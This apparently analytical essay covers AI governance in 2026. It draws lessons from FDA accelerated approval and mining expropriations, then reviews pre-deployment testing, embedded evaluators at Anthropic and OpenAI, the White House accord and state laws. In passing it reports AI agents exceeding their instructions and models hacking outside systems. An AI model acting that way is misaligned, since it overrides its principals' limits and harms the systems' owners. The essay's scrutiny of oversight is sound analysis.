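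Early release also lets rivals use the model in their own research or distill it, which speeds up the whole field. According to the essay, this may be the largest drawback, but the benefits of release probably still outweigh it.

Governments that restrain AI development can also concentrate power, for example by holding back everyone except their own approved laboratory. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the concern that international limits could centralise AI development and give authoritarian states an advantage, but it still supports giving governments the ability to impose such limits.

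Restricting internal use as well would reduce the developer's private advantage. But Anthropic found the worst faults in Mythos Preview only by using it, so a strict limit would have removed the best source of warnings. The company could perhaps have kept the model out of AI research while its staff tried it on other work.

Anthropic has since narrowed the gap by selling the public a safeguarded version of its restricted model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On one test of scientific research reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6 percent and the restricted version scored 75.3 percent. As long as the safeguards hold, ordinary users lose little, and the restrictions mainly affect hacking and dangerous biology, where the misuse argument for limiting access is strongest. This arrangement does not address a newer, unannounced model that Anthropic's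 own researchers may already be using.

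## What happened in other fields when conditions were left until after approval?

When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied on Anthropic's promises about testing later models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted drug companies' promises about later testing since 1992. Many companies kept those promises late, and some fought for years when the test went badly. Foreign mining and oil companies, by contrast, often got good terms from a government before they built anything and lost them afterwards.

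### Selling a drug before the proof is in

A company normally has to show that a new drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, it can start selling a drug for a serious disease on earlier evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if that evidence is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

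Waiting for full proof would have done patients considerable harm. The FDA's accelerated approval programme began during the AIDS crisis, when people were dying while drugs went through long trials. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports Merck's estimate that its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner because of the programme. It also cites an analysis of approvals from 1992 to 2021, in which half had become full approvals, taking a median of 3.2 years.

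The FDA's drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and 104 of them still had incomplete trials, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. At least one trial was overdue for 35 of these approvals. Four were more than five years late, one of them by nearly 12 years. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

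That comes to about $250 million a year per drug, so a company that expects its trial to fail has a strong reason not to hurry. BioPharma Dive names changes in the standard treatment and in the drug's ownership among the main causes of delay, and the figures don't prove that anyone stalled on purpose. Selling the drug also makes the trial harder to run. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a study in which they may receive a placebo, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that enrolment typically falls once a drug is on the market.

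The FDA can reasonably defend its record, because most of the promised evidence arrived, though late. An official told the trade publication Pink Sheet that only 6 percent of products that had held accelerated approval for at least ten years were still on sale without that evidence (*US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*). Some of those were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which nobody can test on patients without an outbreak.

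### Twelve years of Makena

The FDA approved Makena on 3 February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. In the first trial, fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, but the trial was not designed to test whether their babies were healthier. The FDA required a second trial to answer that question. That trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and found no benefit for the babies and no reduction in premature births.

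The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena on 5 October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it, according to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). Witten, who presided, spent much of that time settling disputes over documents and choosing the questions for a panel of outside advisers.

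By then Makena's owner, Covis, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit, but argued that the women in it had been at lower risk and had mostly lived outside the United States. FDA staff had looked for groups of women in the trial who benefited and had found none. The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified the benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective. The FDA withdrew Makena on 6 April 2023, along with eight generic versions (FDA, 2023).

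Fortune (2023) called this the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In earlier cases, companies withdrew their drugs once the FDA made clear that it intended to act. The threat of withdrawal was usually enough, but carrying it out against Covis, which resisted, took two and a half years. The FDA had the legal power to do so throughout, but no quick way to use it, and Covis could keep selling the drug in the meantime.

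### Starting the trial before the sales

On 29 December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, and it can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if the company does not pursue the trial diligently. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days.

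The law does not define "underway". FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) calls for a realistic completion date, enough progress to make that date believable, and at least some patients already enrolled. If FDA expects enrolment to become especially difficult once the drug is on sale, it may require the company to enrol all the trial's patients first. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that have to wait for an outbreak.

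The FDA used the new power in March 2024 to reject Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of enrolment problems in its confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that ten of the 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or completed, and that the exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease.

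Ten out of 11 is a smaller change than it seems, because many companies were already starting confirmatory trials before approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 that later became full approvals. In 79 percent of them, the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA first approved the drug for that use. Those approvals took a median of 2.78 years to become full approvals, compared with 5.59 years for the rest.

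The early start may not explain all of the 2.8-year gap. Tibau and colleagues also found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest, and a company may start early because it trusts its drug. But an FDA analysis reported by The Cancer Letter (2022) found a similar gap among drugs that failed. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it had not begun. Because these drugs failed, their quality cannot explain the difference, though the companies that started early might also have been more diligent.

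The evidence that the new law sped up withdrawals is thinner. Companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals. Makena took 30 months, while Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, took seven under the new law. However, the FDA needed only 11 months to withdraw Avastin's breast cancer approval in 2011, under the old rules. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawals of cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021, but the FDA began that clean-up before Congress acted, so some of the improvement came from powers it already had.

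A strict rule can also keep out a product whose maker needs revenue that depends on approval to pay for the trial. Fewer than 150 Americans have Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that damages the heart. The small company behind Forzinity, a drug for the disease, planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025, and the trial was due to start enrolling patients in early 2026.

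Completing the trial doesn't guarantee that the regulator will act on the result. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in children, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. The FDA still gave it full approval for children who could walk, after parents and campaigners argued that smaller improvements mattered to them. Several patients later died of acute liver failure, and the FDA demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping it. Families protested, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could walk. OpenAI met similar resistance when it removed GPT-4o, though the Elevidys families had more at stake because they believed they were losing their children's best chance.

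A condition on one route to market does little if a company can take another. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025, of which only a little over a quarter were accelerated. The FDA gave many of the others regular approval on similar early measures, without the duty to run a confirmatory trial that comes with accelerated approval. This is not always a loophole, because some early measures are well established. AI developers can similarly avoid a law that applies only to public release by keeping a model for internal use.

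### Could AI regulators copy the drug rule?

The most useful part of the 2022 law for AI is its timing. A regulator could require that evaluators have access and an incident reporting system is running by the day a model goes on sale. Developers, like drug companies, earn money while a promised test remains unfinished. Some tests may also be harder to run after release. A study of whether a chatbot harms teenagers needs a comparison group of similar teenagers who don't use it, and there may be few of them a year after a popular chatbot is released.

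American AI regulators would first need the power to keep a product off the market. The FDA has this power because a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval, which the agency can withhold until the trial begins. AI developers in the United States need no such approval.

Drugs also stay the same long enough to be tested. Makena was the same compound in 2023 as in 2011, whereas Ball observed that AI developers alter their models' weights almost weekly. A three-year trial of an AI model would probably end after people had stopped using the version it tested. A regulator would need shorter tests that developers repeat after major changes, or continuous monitoring.

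Drugs and AI models differ most in the remedies available after release. After the FDA withdrew Makena, nobody could lawfully ship it between states. The FDA acknowledged that distributors and clinics already had some stock, but that stock would be used up or expire. A late condition can work the same way for a hosted model, because the developer can switch the model off. Published weights don't expire, so a late condition on them lacks the threat of withdrawal that backs the drug rule.

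### The obsolescing bargain

In mining, the company, rather than the government, usually regrets leaving conditions until later. The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A country that wants a copper mine has to offer attractive terms, because the company can build elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine and laid a railway to it, it cannot take them away. The government can then raise taxes, demand a share of the ownership or seize the mine. This is the hold-up problem, with the government in the stronger position. In *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) describe the investor's assets as having turned into hostages.

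Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 expropriations in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. The figures build on the work of the political scientist Stephen Kobrin, who counted an expropriation whenever a government forced one or more foreign firms in a single industry to give up their property in a given year. Expropriations became more common from the mid-1960s, peaked in the 1970s and fell sharply after 1980.

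Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries during the period, 28 carried out 374 of the seizures. Nearly all of the 300 could have seized something, so the opportunity alone was clearly not enough to cause a seizure. Kennedy found that 19 of the 28 had come to power through coups, revolutions or violent struggles for independence. He explains the seizures as a political reaction against dependence on foreigners, and adds that these governments' example encouraged others to do the same.

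*Price or politics?* (Duncan, 2006) offers a less ideological explanation. Duncan tracked seven minerals in 27 developing countries and counted any breach of the original deal in the government's favour, including special taxes. Of his 50 cases, 20 were seizures, 12 were forced increases in the government's ownership and 18 were tax increases.

| Period | Expropriations | Average real mineral price (1960–2002 average = 1) |
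|---|---|---|
| 1960–1969 | 12 | 1.03 |
| 1970–1979 | 37 | 1.32 |
| 1980–1989 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 1990–2002 | 0 | 0.67 |

Governments were more likely to break their deals with companies when prices were high. Duncan found no link between broken deals and political crises, except in the first five years after independence. Governments in Australia and Canada also broke deals during price booms. Many early contracts gave the host country an export tax that rose much less than the company's profits, so a boom made the old terms look very bad for the country.

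Prices cannot be the whole explanation, however. They were slightly higher on average in the 1980s than in the 1960s, yet Duncan's count fell from 12 to one. Kobrin suggested several other reasons, which Kennedy reviews. Governments had already nationalised most of the important mines and oil fields by 1976. They had also become better at regulating foreign companies without owning them, resentment of colonial rule had faded, and countries in debt needed new investment. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that the decline continued, as Kobrin had expected. Seizures rose somewhat from the mid-1990s.

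### Why some companies kept their terms

A company is safer if the mine works badly without it. Suppose a mine produces copper worth 100 a year and costs 70 to run. The government collects a fixed tax of 10, and the company keeps 20. If the government seizes the mine, the company's engineers and buyers leave and sales fall by a fraction *q*, while the running costs stay the same. Seizure pays only if

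100(1 − *q*) − 70 > 10,

which means that *q* must be below 20 percent. If the price of copper doubles, the 100 becomes 200, and seizure pays as long as *q* is below 60 percent. A company whose departure would cut sales by 40 percent is therefore safe at the old price and in danger at the new one. The example leaves out the future investors whom a seizure would scare away, so it makes seizure look more attractive than it is.

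Some evidence from outside mining fits this reasoning. In *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (1982), Nathan Fagre and Louis Wells found that American companies in Latin America tended to keep a larger share of their subsidiaries if they had advanced technology or could sell the output through their own networks abroad. This measures the terms the companies obtained, and only indirectly how long those terms lasted. Oil companies can also regain a strong position. A book review published by CAIA, an association of investment professionals, describes states that take over their oil industry, find that it needs new investment and invite the foreign companies back on generous terms. The companies become vulnerable again once they have repaired the equipment.

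For an AI developer, *q* is what a customer would lose without new versions and support, and *q* falls as rivals catch up. When the Pentagon pointed to its other vendors, it was in much the same position as a government that has trained its own mining engineers.

But Anthropic had far less to lose than a company whose only mine could be seized, because a developer can still sell its model to everyone else after a government keeps a copy. The Pentagon had to threaten Anthropic's other business to put it under comparable pressure. Copying also creates a danger that Chile's takeover of its copper mines did not, because a customer's copy of a model can leak to other countries.

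Data centres are much more like mines. A company that builds one abroad cannot easily move it, and the host government controls its land, permits and electricity. That government may have more influence after construction than before, whereas regulators usually lose influence over a model once it is deployed. The host government would still have to be careful, because the chips soon become outdated and the company could refuse to replace them.

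Investors have since gained legal protection against the obsolescing bargain. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that international investment agreements now make it hard for governments to reopen a contract when prices rise or a deposit is richer than expected. Governments therefore have to get the first contract right and provide for events that may never happen. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would constrain American regulators in a similar way. If officials later learned that its standard for blocking a model was too strict, they would have to ask Congress to change it.

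## Which oversight rights have been obtained before deployment, and have they held?

The people who oversee AI developers mostly rely on the developers' promises. Governments have tested leading models before release since 2024, and outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the developers agreed to these arrangements and can end them. Two state attorneys general obtained stronger terms in 2025, when OpenAI needed them to accept its restructuring. Three states have also passed laws that apply without the developers' agreement.

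| Arrangement | Why the developer agreed or has to comply | Penalty for breaking it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the US and UK institutes, from 2024 | Free expert help and good relations with governments | None | The developer or the institute |
| METR's access to Anthropic, October 2026 | A public promise after a run of safety incidents | Bad publicity | Anthropic or METR |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, November 2026 | The same | Bad publicity | OpenAI, which also decides whether to renew the pilots |
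| White House accord, September 2026 | Pressure from the president, and a wish to avoid new laws | None in the accord itself | Any company that signed |
| Attorneys general's conditions, October 2025 | OpenAI needed their consent to restructure | A lawsuit | Not OpenAI alone |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | The law applies without the developer's consent | Legal penalties | The state, Congress or the courts |

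### Testing by government institutes

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI developers promised to let governments test their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute a model before release. That August, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of 2024, the two institutes had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before launch.

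The American institute at first had some legal support. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report their largest training runs and share their safety measures, according to Just Security. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the testing continued. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

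Developers have a selfish reason to keep these agreements going, because they can get free security work from a government that companies usually pay well for. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other tricks to take over the session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

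The agreements are much less useful when testing would disadvantage the developer. They do not appear to guarantee testers a minimum amount of time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a public safety promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of its tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The politicians could do little more than complain, because there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

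American developers have found government testing harder to refuse since June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6. Britain has no comparable power over either company, but its AI Security Institute still gets unusually good access. On 1 December 2026 the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards switched off, a version that OpenAI does not sell to the public. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Testers can therefore get extensive access through a developer's consent, at least while the developer sees a benefit in giving it.

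Testing a finished model also misses much of what can go wrong earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose during development, so no test of a final version could have prevented it. Apollo, which looks for signs that models are deceiving their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every running copy, which evaluators can hardly check from outside.

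### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise covered one month.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. METR had no power to demand this access, but the developers were under pressure from elsewhere. New cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a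 valuation of more than $2 trillion and had to persuade investors that safety problems would not get in the way, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Six people from METR have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can insist on removing information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it designs its models. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

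Those terms are a clear improvement on the previous ones, under which METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The previous terms let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers had only METR's word for that, and an evaluator who knows that the company can suppress a review may write a milder one.

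Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. These evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR does.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Two of the four assessors published enough detail for a comparison.

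| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | A small team for six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one used only internally, and selected tests |
| What the company may take out | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
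| Further limits | METR may criticise a cut but not reveal what was in it | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models used only internally |

The rule on conversations could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the records. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for formal confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that it declined. OpenAI has a fair reason to want this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken, but the rule also gives the company a say over whether the most awkward evidence is published. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits to the public as essential to the deal.

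Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses restrictions on the pilot. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what it got. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal models. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, it could not publish that finding. Its complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI.

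METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and may set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, writes that this looks more like contract work than assessment. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. OpenAI can ask any of the assessors to make cuts or delay publication.

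NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to set it up. Both judgements seem right, and the programme is restrictive because it was voluntary. No outsider could have penalised OpenAI for falling short of Altman's promise, so OpenAI decided how much of it to keep.

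### What METR could publish and what Parliament could not get

METR soon used its access to Anthropic to produce its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though it said it was basing this on what it expected from future models. METR's review may not have caused that statement, but METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public just before a share sale.

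For this review, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. METR published a second report the same day on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British office, refused on 4 December because the withheld material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a decision not to publish material is no reason to withhold it from a committee whose job is scrutiny.

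Byrne's argument is stronger on this point. The harm White describes comes from rivals reading the material, and they could read a confidential copy only if it leaked. That is a real risk because a parliamentary committee is far less secure than a leading developer, but Anthropic could let a few members read the report in a locked room. Whatever it decides, the letters make clear that Anthropic holds the right to grant access. It gave METR access, but this did not give an elected body any.

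Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had predicted much of this in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges argued that METR was too small, too close to the company socially and without any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The October terms answered part of the criticism by removing the veto, and METR's November findings don't seem to favour Anthropic. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority.

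### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed under SpaceX in later statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: a company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee all of it.

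The companies gave no dates in September, but they agreed on some at a meeting with the president's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review their compliance.

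A company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and that each company chooses its own auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have both presented their embedded evaluators as part of keeping the accord, so the accord may add little to what they had already promised. It could change more at companies that had not announced embedded evaluators.

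The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. The signatories acknowledged that laws might eventually follow. But Trump had just resisted calls for new safety rules, so he could not threaten legislation very convincingly, which probably explains why he got so little from the companies. A company that openly withdrew would face only criticism, though one that announced an auditor and never hired one might have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving its customers.

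### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

A developer can openly withdraw a safety promise, as Anthropic has done. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. On 24 February 2026, it published a new version without that unilateral commitment. Amodei met Hegseth at the Pentagon the same day, but the company had been working on the revision for some time, and the two events appear unrelated.

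Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still says it would consider delaying development if it believed it was in the lead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

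The reasoning fits the general pattern of developers breaking promises when keeping them would do more harm to the developer. Suppose that breaking a promise to pause would do a developer 30 units of harm through lost trust. The developer will keep its word if pausing would do 10 units of harm because no rival is close, but not if it would do 50 because three rivals would overtake it. A rule that made the rivals pause too would bring the harm from pausing back down towards 10, so Anthropic can consistently drop its own pledge and ask for a law. Amodei called on the companies to slow down together in his September essay, and White's letter mentions Amodei's later proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself.

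But rivals were always likely to be close behind, and a promise to pause is most useful when they are. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He also worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by the 24th, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

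Under the revised policy, Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its safeguards are not ready, but in exchange it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. METR examined one of these reports in its autumn reviews. As a result, outsiders learned in November that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold, which they might not have learned under the old policy.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

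Even an evaluator with broad formal access depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

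The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack over the summer using laptops supplied by OpenAI and thousands of the company's logs, so OpenAI had clearly approved some contact, but it may still have forbidden particular disclosures. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule without seeing what they sent and what the rules said at the time.

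Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they may share with an evaluator now have a strong reason to share less. OpenAI's November rules clarify the position by setting out a procedure for staff conversations, but they also put the company between its employees and the public. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to speak freely, though it could change that policy too.

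California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. The law does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so a researcher who takes a concern to an evaluator such as METR has much weaker protection than one who takes it to the state, even if METR is better able to understand it.

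### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business to raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the reorganisation. Even a delay would have been expensive, because SoftBank, the Japanese investor, could cut its planned investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished by the end of the year.

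Few regulators of AI have had such a strong position, and the two used it. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the charity's control of the business. On 28 October the attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, on several conditions:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company.
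- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards.
- OpenAI must give the Delaware attorney general advance notice of significant changes to how it is governed.

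OpenAI completed its restructuring more than a year ago, so the attorneys general can no longer threaten to block it. Their conditions still apply, though, and they can sue if OpenAI breaks them. Anthropic's pause commitment was weaker because Anthropic could delete it by publishing a new document. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack concerns a different complaint, but it makes the threat of court action against OpenAI more believable.

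The arrangement is weak because it depends on the committee choosing to use its power. The committee's members come from the Foundation's board, which at first overlapped almost entirely with the company's. The conditions required at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. The attorneys general cannot order the committee to stop a particular model, and there is no public sign that it has stopped one. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings never reached the committee, it could not have acted on them.

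The conditions may prove useful in a way nobody planned in 2025. If there is a disagreement over access or cuts, Transluce can take it to the committee, which will also receive Transluce's full findings on internal models. A six-week voluntary pilot can thus give information to a body that OpenAI cannot simply abolish.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws apply to the largest developers. California and New York both set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. All three laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In California, these include the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

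California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, and the state has already opened registration for the companies it covers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord should be at work at least a year earlier, but a company can decline to renew them.

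The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading companies it is trivial. The laws probably work mainly by embarrassing developers and creating evidence for other lawsuits. Developers also have bargaining power over laws, most of it before they pass. The bill New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under heavy industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated both provisions down before she would sign.

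Developers also partly decide what these duties are, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published safety framework, however strict or vague it is. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

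A developer cannot opt out of the reporting duties, the fines or the Illinois audits, even if its interests change. Its best chance of escaping them is federal action. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Just Security describes a White House plan from the following spring to have Congress override state regulation of leading models. Anthropic's draft bill would also have overridden some state regulation. A federal law could replace the state duties with stronger ones, but it could equally remove the only oversight rights in the United States that cover several developers and do not need their consent.

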